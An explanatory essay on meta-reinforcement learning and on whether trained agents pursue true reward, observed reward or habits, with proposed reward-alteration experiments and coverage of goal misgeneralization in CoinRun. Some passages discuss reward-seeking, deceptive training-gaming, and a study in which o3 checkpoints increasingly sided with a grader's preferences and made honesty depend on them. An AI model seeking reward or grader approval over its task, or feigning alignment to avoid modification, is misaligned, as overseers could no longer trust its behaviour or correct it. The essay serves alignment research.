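# Meta-trained agents on unfamiliar tasks and altered reward signals

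## How a meta-trained agent learns, and what it might be pursuing

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. After training, the agent's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how its neural network responds to an input, stay fixed. The agent holds what it learns about a new task in memory, and in many designs it learns partly from a record of the rewards it has earned so far. These agents can adapt to a new task within a few attempts, but they can also fail badly when the task is of a kind that never appeared in training or when an experimenter alters their rewards. AI safety researchers are interested in these failures because they may reveal what the agent had been pursuing all along, if anything.

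Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) deals with a single task. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game. The state covers the track, the car's speed and the time since the start, and the actions are steering, accelerating and braking. The reward can simply be 1 for reaching the finish and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, normally discounting later rewards so finishing sooner is worth more.

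All this takes a great deal of experience. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, noted that the best Atari-playing systems then needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master one game, compared with two hours for a human player. They blamed the lack of a good prior, without which the network has to rebuild its knowledge of the world from scratch each time. Meta-RL is an attempt to give the network that prior through training.

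### Two loops

A meta-trained agent learns through two loops. The outer loop slowly changes the agent's weights using reward from many tasks, and the inner loop adapts quickly within one task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the inner loop as a function that takes the data gathered so far on a task and returns a policy. In meta-RL the outer loop learns this function, which a person would write in ordinary RL. The survey gives the example of a robot cook trained across many kitchens, which would already know how stoves work and would only have to find out where the pots are in a new home.

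Meta-training takes a lot of data, since the outer loop has to train a whole learning procedure. Beck and colleagues also point out that this procedure is fitted to the training tasks, which may make it worse at other tasks.

In MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), the outer loop chooses the starting weights, and the inner loop adjusts them with a step or two of gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights. The weights therefore keep changing at test time. Most agents that adapt with fixed weights derive from a different design, RL², which two groups published in 2016. Duan and colleagues gave it the name, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues presented it in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

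### RL² step by step

The simplest task that shows how the design works is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each lever pays 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Without being given the probabilities, the agent has to get as many payouts as it can from, say, a hundred pulls.

Training starts by drawing a task, here the two payout probabilities, from a distribution and clearing the network's memory. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a set of internal numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. At every step it receives the current observation (a bandit provides almost none), its last action and the resulting reward. Duan and colleagues add a flag that marks the end of an attempt. The network uses these inputs to update the hidden state and outputs a probability for each action. The agent samples an action, the environment returns a reward, and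 the cycle repeats.

A trial is a single attempt at a task, such as one pull of a lever or one run through a maze, and an episode is the whole series of trials on the same task. Wang and colleagues use the terms this way, while Duan and colleagues and Beck and colleagues swap them. When a trial ends, the environment returns to a starting state, but the agent's hidden state, which is its memory, carries over. The memory is cleared only when the episode ends and a new task begins.

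Meanwhile, an off-the-shelf RL algorithm adjusts the weights to raise total reward over the whole episode rather than over each trial. This matters because an optimiser that counted each trial separately would give no credit for information that is only useful in the next one. Duan and colleagues also trained agents in mazes, where they gained 1 point for reaching a target and lost 0.04 for each time step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. The maze and the target stayed the same for several trials, so an agent could raise its total reward by searching the maze efficiently at first and then heading straight for the target.

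In symbols, adapting the notation of Beck and colleagues, the outer objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid M, \theta)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $M$ for a task drawn from the training distribution $p(M)$, and $\tau$ for everything that happens in one episode of $H$ trials with $T$ steps each. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The inner expectation averages over randomness within a task, and the outer one averages over tasks. The agent uses the same $\theta$ for every task, so any difference in its behavior between tasks must come from the history in its memory.

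The method works, at least on tasks like those in training. Duan and colleagues drew payout probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and tested the trained network on new bandits. With 5 arms and 100 pulls, it earned 78.7 on average, against 49.9 for random pulling and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed method that is Bayes-optimal (no strategy earns more on average, given the prior) in a closely related setting. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the network could represent the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it. A trained agent can therefore fall short of the outer objective, which is what training selects for, even on tasks like those it was trained on.

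### Reward enters twice

In most reinforcement learning, the network never receives its reward. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) explains that the training code collects some runs, scores the actions with a reward function, and changes the parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. Because the model never sees the reward, the essay concludes that whatever goal the model acquires will be something other than getting reward.

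That premise does not hold for RL². As Wang and colleagues describe, the reward for each step goes both to the algorithm that tunes the weights and to the network, which receives it as an input on the next step. The network needs this input because tasks often differ in what they reward. Beck and colleagues give this as the reason for including the last reward in the observation, which other problems with hidden information generally do not do. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, performance on every bandit task dropped to chance.

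During normal training, the true reward, which the experimenter uses to score the agent, always equals the observed reward, which the agent receives as input. An agent whose behaviour depends on one therefore earns exactly as much as an agent whose behaviour depends on the other, so the outer loop does not favour either. After training, the weights are frozen, and of the two rewards only the observed one can still affect what the agent does. An experimenter can then change the observed reward and keep scoring the agent by the true reward.

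How much an agent relies on its reward input can vary. Bandits are an extreme case of reliance because the reward is all there is to learn from. In the maze, the network also receives an image, and could tell from that alone that it had reached the target. The AI safety company Conjecture, in *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), lists what an agent needs in order to develop an inner loop: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with its own past actions, a memory, and a distribution of tasks. A reward input is one way to meet the first condition, but Conjecture argues that ordinary training usually meets all four without a reward input. The argument relies on counting a single maze with random starting positions as a distribution of tasks, which Conjecture admits is somewhat pedantic. Still, it gives a good reason to expect that an agent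 in a visually rich world might make little use of its reward input, even when it receives one at every step.

### The same idea in transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes the stored sequence of observations, actions and rewards as its input, called the context, so it does not have to compress its history into a hidden state. In-context reinforcement learning means improving at a task by using the information in the context, without any change to the weights. Its characteristic sign is that performance rises as the context fills with experience of the task. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this kind of learning to the two papers of 2016 and credit Laskin and colleagues with coining the term in 2023.

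Some of these transformers are trained by reinforcement learning, with reward playing the same two roles as in RL². Others learn by prediction. In Algorithm Distillation, researchers record an ordinary RL algorithm throughout its learning on a task, then train a transformer to predict the recorded actions. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer instead learns to predict the best action for a task from a sample of interactions with it. Both methods update the weights to reduce the error in the predicted action. Reward appears in the input and underlies the choice of which actions to copy, but no training step directly optimises for it. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found that trained models of the decision-pretrained type depart from the exact Bayesian behaviour that theory predicts for an idealised version.

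Most of this research trains small models from scratch for games or robotics, according to *Reward Is Enough* (2025), though some uses existing language models for the same purpose.

### Unseen tasks and out-of-distribution tasks

Every test of a meta-trained agent uses tasks the agent has not met, because otherwise it would have nothing to adapt to. An agent trained on bandits with payout probabilities drawn between 0 and 1 has almost certainly never played the pair 0.37 and 0.81. That task is unseen, but the process that generated the training tasks could have produced it. The same process could never have produced a bandit whose better arm switches halfway through.

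*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a task $M$ as out of distribution when $p_{\text{train}}(M) = 0$ and $p_{\text{test}}(M) > 0$, where $p$ is a density if tasks vary continuously. In one of the paper's set-ups, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a goal on the rim. The training goals all lie in one quarter of the rim and the test goals in another. In a second set-up, a simulated cheetah trains on running forwards and then has to run backwards. The boundary is less sharp in practice, because an agent that meets such a task once in a million training draws is hardly better prepared for it than one that never does.

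RL² has no guarantee on tasks outside its training distribution. Xiong and colleagues explain that the network may have no way to encode such a task in its hidden state, and even if it does, the fixed weights may not turn that hidden state into sensible actions. Even an infinite amount of experience may not help. A task with $p(M) = 0$ adds nothing to the average in the outer objective, so training never scored the agent's behaviour on it, and what the agent does there carries over from how it handled other tasks.

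### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what training optimises a system for from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer selected it for that, but the cap does not itself search for ways to hold water. In their example of a trained agent, reaching a door in a maze earns reward, and every door in training is red. The goals "reach doors" and "reach red things" fit the training record equally well, and lead to different behaviour only when the doors are blue and something else is red.

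A meta-trained agent that receives reward as an input has this ambiguity and another, because it might be pursuing the reward signal itself. Suppose an agent has tried both arms of a bandit and now pulls the left one every time.

- If it pursues the outer objective, it stays on the left because that arm earns more true reward, and the numbers on its input matter only as evidence of this.
- If it pursues the observed reward, it stays because pulling left brings higher numbers on the input, whatever those numbers stand for.
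- If the task prior explains the behaviour, it stays because an arm that started well was usually the better arm in training, and the weights contain a routine fitted to that regularity.

The task-prior explanation requires the fewest assumptions about goals. Moeini and colleagues report a similar hypothesis for why the early agents did poorly on unfamiliar tasks: the network identifies the training tasks most like the current one, then acts as if it were in one of them. That would look like learning as long as the test tasks resembled the training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues thought the two 2016 papers were the closest that existing research had come to producing learned optimisers. But by their definition, an optimiser must run an internal search guided by an explicit objective, and a score that rises over a hundred pulls does not establish that the agent does this.

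It is disputed whether receiving reward as an input makes an agent more likely to pursue reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies it, so training gives no special advantage to agents that care about reward itself. Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the algorithms in both 2016 papers, and makes no exception for agents that receive their reward as an input. The essay concedes that a broad range of training tasks might favour reward-focused computation, because it would be useful in all of them, while each task-specific habit is useful in only a few. This concession seems more important for meta-RL than the essay suggests, because meta-RL training is extremely broad and an agent in a bandit task cannot do without the reward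 input. But it doesn't show that the agent aims at reward itself, since the agent might need the reward input only as information about something else it is pursuing.

These explanations are compatible. An agent could pursue true reward and still fail on an unfamiliar task because its built-in assumptions about likely tasks lead it to misread the evidence. To an observer, that failure would look like the agent continuing a habit. Observing the agent under training conditions cannot show which explanations apply, so Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) proposed training an agent with its reward as an input and then altering that input at test time.

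## What changing the reward an agent sees could show

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger sketches an experiment in which an agent receives the previous step's reward as an input, which he calls a reward side-channel. The experimenter alters this input at test time and measures how far the agent keeps optimising the original reward and how far it switches to the new one. Hubinger also suggests giving the agent a memory so that it could add up reward over many steps if it had a use for the total.

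The proposal includes two comparison agents. One never receives its reward, so any goal it has must be in its weights. The other is shown, before it chooses, the reward each available action would bring at the next step. It can do fairly well by picking the action with the largest reward, which makes relying on the input about as easy as possible. This is harder for the main agent, which receives its reward a step late and has to work out what produced it.

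Hubinger also suggested adding noise to the observed reward, or replacing it with a function of the reward, such as the output of a randomly initialised neural network. Adding noise would show how reliable the observed reward has to be before an agent learns to depend on it. A random network's output can still carry information about the reward, but a higher number no longer means a better result, so an agent could use the output only by learning how it relates to the reward.

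### Goals in the weights and goals in the environment

The experiment is meant to distinguish two ways an agent might acquire a goal. In internalisation, training writes the goal into the agent's weights. In modelling, the agent builds a model of its environment that includes a description of the goal, and acts on that description. In a comment under the post, Hubinger predicted that a purely internalising agent would either do badly on both rewards or still succeed only at the old one. A purely modelling agent would fail at the old reward and succeed at the new one, and Hubinger most wanted to know what conditions would produce this result.

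Poor performance on both rewards is hard to interpret, because an agent that simply breaks down when it receives unfamiliar numbers would also do badly on both. Success at the new reward is ambiguous too, because an agent would follow the altered number under either of the two forms of modelling that Hubinger distinguished. In the corrigible form, training makes the agent's objective point at whatever the description says, while in the deceptive form, the agent serves the described goal only so that training leaves it in place.

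The test is also harder to interpret for meta-trained agents. Hubinger proposed it for RL agents in general, and an agent that always faces the same task could do without the reward input. But a bandit agent needs that input, so any agent that has learned to play bandits will tend to follow an altered reward. An experimenter who sees this learns little about the agent's aims.

### What each explanation predicts

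A more informative test needs a second source of evidence about the true reward. For example, a maze could have four doors on the left and four on the right. One door gives a point throughout an episode, and the agent has many trials to find it. In training, the rewarded door is always on the left. Whenever the agent earns a point, its reward input is 1 and a lamp in its field of view lights up. Otherwise the input is 0 and the lamp stays dark. At test time, the experimenter can change the reward input without changing how the lamp works.

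Training might have produced a habit, for example, of trying doors on the left until one gives a 1, then repeating that choice. The table compares this habit with pursuing true reward and pursuing observed reward. An asterisk marks a prediction that matches another in the same row.

| Test | Agent pursues true reward | Agent pursues observed reward | Agent follows the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted task: the paying door is on the right, and the input is accurate | Gives up on the left and finds the paying door* | Gives up on the left and finds the paying door* | Keeps trying doors on the left |
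| Inverted reward: the input shows 0 at the paying door and 1 at the others | Settles on the paying door, going by the lamp | Settles on a door that pays nothing* | Settles on a door that pays nothing* |
| Constant reward: the input always shows 1 | Settles on the paying door, going by the lamp | Stays with the first door it tries* | Stays with the first door it tries* |
| Removed reward: the input always shows 0 | Settles on the paying door, going by the lamp | Keeps searching, eventually on the right as well | Keeps searching on the left |

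No single test can show whether an agent is pursuing the number or following a habit that depends on the number. An agent that follows an inverted reward could be doing either, so the experimenter would also need the shifted task. Failure on that task is still hard to interpret. Four misses on the left could never happen in training, so an agent that then starts again on the left may be following a habit, or it may be pursuing the point while firmly assuming that doors on the right never give one.

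Without the lamp, the predictions for true reward and observed reward would be the same in every row. A bandit has no lamp, and inverting its rewards is an especially uninformative test. If an experimenter swaps the 0s and 1s that the agent sees, an arm with payout probability $p$ looks like an arm with probability $1-p$. With a uniform training distribution like that of Duan and colleagues, the result looks like another ordinary bandit, so a well-trained agent will settle on the worse arm whatever it is pursuing. The drop to chance that Wang and colleagues saw without the reward input fits all three explanations for much the same reason.

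Even with the lamp, the predictions for an agent that wants true reward assume that it would trust the lamp over the number. The two always agreed in training, so the agent had no chance to learn which to trust when they conflict. An agent that wanted true reward but trusted the number would behave exactly like one that wanted the number. An agent that followed the lamp might also want lit lamps rather than true reward.

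### Using reward as evidence and valuing it

An agent could use its reward input as information about something else it values, just as a driver watches the fuel gauge to know how much fuel is in the tank. That driver would not be pleased to have a gauge stuck on full. The agent could also value the number itself, like a driver who cared only about the position of the needle.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The definition is meant to pick out agents that value reward itself. Turner's example is a choice between eating pizza without the pleasure and having the pleasure without the pizza, and he concedes in a footnote that most people would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent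 reward explicitly or to search for ways of getting it.

In the maze, this choice would be between a door that lights the lamp and shows 0 and a door that leaves the lamp dark and shows 1. But an agent that chose the 1 might still be treating the number as the better evidence, so the experimenter has to give it a reason to distrust the number. The training mazes could include other unreliable instruments, each with a warning sign beside it, so that the agent learns to discount any instrument with a sign. At test time, the experimenter puts the sign beside the reward number for the first time. An agent that uses the number only as evidence should switch to the lamp, while an agent that values the number itself has no reason to. However, an agent that ignores the sign may only have failed to apply the lesson to a new instrument.

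Training with warnings on the reward number itself would be easier to get working but would show less, because the outer loop would penalise agents for chasing false numbers. The experimenter would then be studying agents already trained not to do this.

A recent experiment on language models partly separates evidence from value. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader, the system that scores its answers, without changing the reward itself. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and that some other authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The difference in how often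 the two copies wrote comprehensions measured how far the model favoured the grader's preference over the other authority's.

The test includes a rival authority because a model that learns only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and change its style to please the user. When Højmark and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, the models sided with the grader more as reinforcement learning went on, while comparisons that left the grader out stayed near zero. In a test where finishing a coding task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor, the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did.

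This is good evidence that beliefs about reward affected behaviour. It doesn't establish that the models valued reward for its own sake, because the paper's definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

### The outer objective on a task outside training

The outer objective doesn't determine the true reward in the shifted maze, although the table is based on the assumption that there is one. "A point for the rewarded door" and "a point for the rewarded door if it is on the left" give the same score on every training task, so they give the same value of $J(\theta)$ for any weights, and training can't favour one over the other.

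*Outer vs inner misalignment* points out that an agent's behaviour in a test environment doesn't depend on how the original reward function would score that environment. A researcher who reports that an agent failed to pursue the outer objective on a new task is judging it by their own extension of the scoring rule. That extension is often obvious to a person, but the agent had no access to it, so the failure is a mismatch between how the researcher and the agent extended the same training record.

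Altered rewards make this worse. Without the lamp, an agent can't distinguish a maze with an inverted reward input from one where the other seven doors give reward and the input is accurate, though the experimenter knows which it is. The agent can pursue true reward only if something else it observes differs between the two mazes and its training has given it some reason to rely on that difference.

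### Whether the agent has any objective

The agent may have no aim, only a collection of rules that worked in training. Researchers argued about this on the AI Alignment Forum after Scholl's *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020) summarised an interview with Botvinick, then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. Botvinick said his group trained recurrent networks on series of related tasks and was surprised to find that a second learning algorithm had emerged inside the network. One reader called the result evidence that learned optimisers would be hard to avoid, then became less sure after reading a reply by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher.

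Shah called the result "extremely basic RL theory". When an agent can't observe everything that matters, a good policy has to depend on what has happened so far, so successful training will produce one that does. Shah accepted that one could call this a learning algorithm, but objected to treating it as new. Hubinger agreed that the result was not evidence about the network's internal structure, and so could not show whether the network was an optimiser in the sense of *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

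Another commenter suggested a simple rule that might explain the behaviour in one of the tasks, where the agent repeatedly chooses between two images and the better image changes from time to time. Nine times out of ten, the agent would pick whichever image brought the most reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise it would pick at random. A reply pointed out that this rule is not optimal and would need only one neuron to track the winning image. Meta-RL researchers usually argue that their networks do something closer to Bayesian inference, keeping the running statistics that an optimal learner would need.

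That reply seems right, and good enough performance can rule out a crude rule. But it addresses how well the agent learns which image is rewarded, not what aim that learning serves. An agent can also steer towards an outcome without comparing alternatives, as a thermostat does, so a lack of internal search wouldn't show that it has no aim in the looser sense.

The writer Gwern used a similar example to argue against Turner in a 2024 forum thread, *When is reward ever the optimization target*. A simple network with no inputs learns that the left arm of a bandit gives reward. If training stops and the arms' rewards are swapped, it keeps choosing left. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards will pick the wrong arm a few times and then switch, even though its weights are frozen. Gwern concluded that a model-free training algorithm, which uses no model of the environment, had produced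 an inner algorithm that has such a model and optimises reward.

The example depends on arms that sometimes swap during training, since the network has to learn how likely a swap is. It also establishes less than Gwern wanted, because the same answer includes a one-line program that could replace the network once the problem is solved. The program repeats the last action if past rewards add up to more than five, and otherwise switches. Gwern offered it to show that simple rules can replace planning that takes more computation. But if the program can replace the network in this task, the network's behaviour in the task can't show that it was planning.

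Gwern has a stronger case when he objects to inferring what an agent is like from the algorithm that trained it. Evolution can't plan, yet it produced people who plan how to win at Go. Turner uses evolution for the opposite purpose, pointing out that it selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that primarily pursue it. Both are right about evolution, and together their examples suggest that selecting for reward neither guarantees nor prevents an agent that pursues reward.

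Turner also argues that an agent will learn to care about things like putting away trash before it has any thoughts about reward, and that by the time it understands reward, it will see that pursuing reward would change what it cares about and will avoid doing so. This argument applies poorly to a bandit agent, whose task has nothing like trash to care about. Such an agent also can't beat chance until it uses its reward input, so using that input must be among the first things training reinforces.

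The dispute has narrowed since. In a review of Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi defended the claim that training doesn't by definition produce reward-maximisers, but considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely in practice. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy mathematical model to study when training would favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety can make up for a low initial probability of it. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits Turner's concession about broad training.

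Much of the disagreement over rules and objectives then becomes one of degree. "Repeat what was followed by a 1" is a rule, but an agent that does whatever raises the number across many unfamiliar situations, even when this means abandoning the task, meets Turner's definition of a reward optimiser however it works internally. The objection is strongest when an agent's rules work only in a narrow range of tasks.

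### The agent that ran past the coin

Even in a simple game like CoinRun, it can be hard to tell what goal a trained agent is pursuing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to cross a level from left to right, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin worth 10 points, which was the only source of reward. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The coin still had some effect on its behaviour, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent would have if the coin had been invisible. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

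"Run right" and "reach the wall" both fit this behaviour, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But its critic, the component that learns to predict future reward and helps to train the policy, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the critic's values. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the agent may not have a single objective.

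Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to decide whether a policy is pursuing a wrong goal or merely malfunctioning. They compare how well two families of explanation predict its path $\tau$ through the environment. One family consists of agents pursuing various possible goals, and the other of "devices" that follow fixed rules. A policy with low test reward counts as pursuing a wrong goal if, on average over its paths,

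$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In a small grid, one policy went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. The negative log-probability of its path was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, where lower means a better fit. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a new point. Its figures were 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, a slightly better fit for the device.

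This makes the heuristics objection testable, at least in a small grid. In larger environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and the answer depends on which goals the researcher includes and how likely each seems beforehand. "Goal-directed" here means only that a goal predicts the agent's behaviour better than a fixed rule does. The paper doesn't present the CoinRun agent as running an internal search.

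The CoinRun agent had no memory and did not receive reward as an input, so it could not discover that running right was no longer rewarded. A meta-trained agent in the same position would see a reward of 0 after running right and could try something else on the next trial. Running right on the first trial would be a sensible guess from its training, but still doing so on the tenth would be much stronger evidence of a habit.

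## What theory predicts outside the training tasks

The number of failures an agent should tolerate before abandoning a habit depends on how often the habit failed in training. A two-armed bandit with only two possible tasks gives an exact example. In task L, arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.9 and arm 2 with probability 0.1. In task R, the probabilities are reversed. Suppose training uses each task half the time, and the agent starts by pulling arm 1 and gets no reward. This happens in 10% of L episodes and 90% of R episodes, so 90% of the training episodes that begin this way are R. Weights that make the agent choose arm 2 next therefore earn more reward in the outer loop.

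A network that maximizes reward on its training episodes will act as if it had applied Bayes' rule, even though nobody programmed the rule into it. This is because, among training episodes that share a history, the tasks occur in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule would assign.

### Why full training gives a Bayesian agent

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended this argument to agents with memory in general. Their simplest example is a network that predicts tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally common in training, the best estimate of the chance of heads after $x$ heads and $y$ tails is $(x+1)/(x+y+2)$, so the network only needs to remember two counts. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences of 10 tosses and plotted its memory states, which closely resembled the grid theory predicts, with a point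 for each pair of counts.

For agents that act, they describe two ways of training. In one, an expert who knows the task supplies the right action at each step, and the network learns to predict it. When fully trained, the network chooses action $a$ after history $h$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_M P(M \mid h)\,\pi_M(a \mid h)$$

Here $\pi_M$ is the expert's policy for task $M$, and $P(M \mid h)$ is the posterior probability of that task given the history. Only the results of the agent's past actions count as evidence about the task, not the actions themselves, because the agent chose them without knowing the task. This rule is Thompson sampling, in which the agent guesses a task in proportion to its probability and then does what would be best in it. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns in much the same way.

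RL² agents have no expert to copy and learn from reward, so a different formula applies to them. After full training, such an agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) = \sum_M P(M \mid h)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k \ge t} r_k \;\middle|\; M, h, a\right]$$

which is the reward it can expect over the rest of the episode, averaged over the tasks it might be in. This is the Bayes-optimal policy. Unlike Thompson sampling, it gives an action credit for the information it brings. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, built a bandit that shows the difference. It has 20 arms and 16 possible tasks, and four of the arms never pay much but quickly reveal which task the agent is in. A Thompson sampler never pulls those four, because no expert would. A method that looks one step ahead pulls one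 of them first, and with the right prior it earned much more over 10 pulls than any of the Thompson samplers.

The result for RL² agents assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training finds it. Training failed to find it for Duan and colleagues' 50-armed bandit agent.

### How closely trained networks match the theory

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory's prediction on 14 kinds of task for which they could compute the optimal solution. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting coin tosses or draws from a bell curve, and four were two-armed bandits. They trained ten networks on each kind of task, in episodes of 20 steps. They compared the networks with the optimal agents by their forecasts at each step on the prediction tasks, and by the rewards earned on the bandits, because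 several policies can be optimal there. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents on both.

Two agents can behave alike while computing different things, so the researchers also compared the agents' memories. They gave a trained network and an optimal agent the same history, then trained another network to translate one agent's memory into the other's. A well-translated memory should lead to the same output as the original. Translating the trained network's memory into the optimal agent's worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed.

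The likely reason is that the trained network stores more information than it needs. The optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts are the same. The trained network may be in a different state after each sequence, in which case the optimal agent's state doesn't correspond to a single state of the network. Training doesn't penalise this redundancy.

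Good translation of the memories is weak evidence by itself, because even untrained networks did fairly well on that measure on the bandit tasks. A large random network tends to keep a distinct trace of everything it has received. The comparison is convincing because the outputs also match.

The evidence covers a narrow range of conditions. Every task was simple enough to solve exactly, and the test tasks came from the training distribution. For the bandits, the researchers compared the two agents' memories only on histories generated by the trained network, which excludes any history that its own choices would never produce. The match between the agents also does not show whether the network is pursuing true or observed reward, since the same policy is optimal for both in training.

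### The same algorithm with different priors

In the two-task bandit, both arms are equally informative, because a miss on arm 1 is exactly as likely as a payout on arm 2 in either task. The agent has no reason to explore, and the Bayes-optimal policy is just to pull whichever arm is more likely to be the good one. Each unrewarded pull of arm 1 changes the odds of task L as follows:

$$\frac{P(L \mid h, \text{miss})}{P(R \mid h, \text{miss})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{P(L \mid h)}{P(R \mid h)}$$

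So a miss on arm 1 divides the odds of L by 9, and a payout multiplies them by 9.

An agent that starts at even odds switches to arm 2 after one miss, which brings the odds to 1 to 9. If 99% of the training episodes were L, the agent starts at 99 to 1. The first miss lowers the odds to 11 to 1 and the second to about 1.2 to 1, so the agent stays on arm 1 until the third miss makes them about 1 to 7. Even an agent that starts at a million to one switches after seven misses, but an agent trained only on L starts out certain, and no number of misses will change its choice.

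Suppose an experimenter tests these agents on task R with accurate rewards and on task L with the observed reward inverted. In the second test, arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.9 but appears to do so with probability 0.1, and arm 2 does the reverse. Each agent receives the same inputs with the same probabilities in both tests, so it must behave the same way in both, and only its true score differs.

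| Odds of L to R in training | Misses on arm 1 needed to switch | Where the agent settles in both tests | True payout in task R, accurate reward | True payout in task L, inverted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | Arm 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 99 to 1 | 3 | Arm 2, after about four pulls on average | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only L | No number is enough | Arm 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The agent with even odds looks like a reward follower, because it pursues the number on its input even when it loses most of its true reward by doing so. The agent trained only on L seems to act from habit in task R, where it keeps pulling an arm that rarely gives a reward. Under inverted rewards, the same agent seems to recognize that the numbers are false and to pursue true reward, although it isn't responding to the numbers at all. The agent that starts at 99 to 1 would seem to act from habit in a test of two pulls and to follow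 the reward number in a test of twenty.

All of these agents use the same algorithm, and each earns as much true reward as possible on its own training distribution. Anyone who wants to infer an agent's aims from experiments that corrupt its reward therefore has to know how common each task was in training.

Inverting the reward signal in a few training episodes would not stop an agent from following it. If 1% of episodes had inverted rewards, the signal would still be right in the other 99%, so following it would be the best policy unless something else in the environment revealed the inversion.

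### Beliefs that the agent never tests

An agent with certain priors can stick to a habit even when it has some doubt. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment and always takes the Bayes-optimal action. For any computable policy, such as always pulling arm 1, they construct a prior that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates.

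While the agent follows the policy, this environment makes the same predictions as a normal one, so no evidence can count against it. AIXI will therefore keep following the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, in which case it has little to lose by deviating. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They show that, for agents with a finite lifetime, any policy can be made the only optimal one by choosing a prior of this kind.

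In the two-task bandit, each pull of the favoured arm also tests the belief that it is the better arm, so a small doubt can grow. With a dogmatic prior, the agent never takes the action that would test its belief. A meta-trained agent could have a similar problem if its training bandits included a third arm that always ended the episode without a reward. It would learn to avoid that arm, so it would never discover if the arm gave a reward every time in a test.

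*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can ease the problem for AIXI. Training for reward wouldn't produce that exploration in the three-armed example, because pulling the third arm always lost reward.

The theorem also means that knowing a policy is optimal under some prior reveals almost nothing about it. The theory of meta-trained agents makes real predictions only because their prior comes from a training distribution that the experimenter can inspect.

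### How much a wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward a Thompson sampler loses by having the wrong prior. If the test tasks come from a distribution $p$ and the agent's prior is $q$, then

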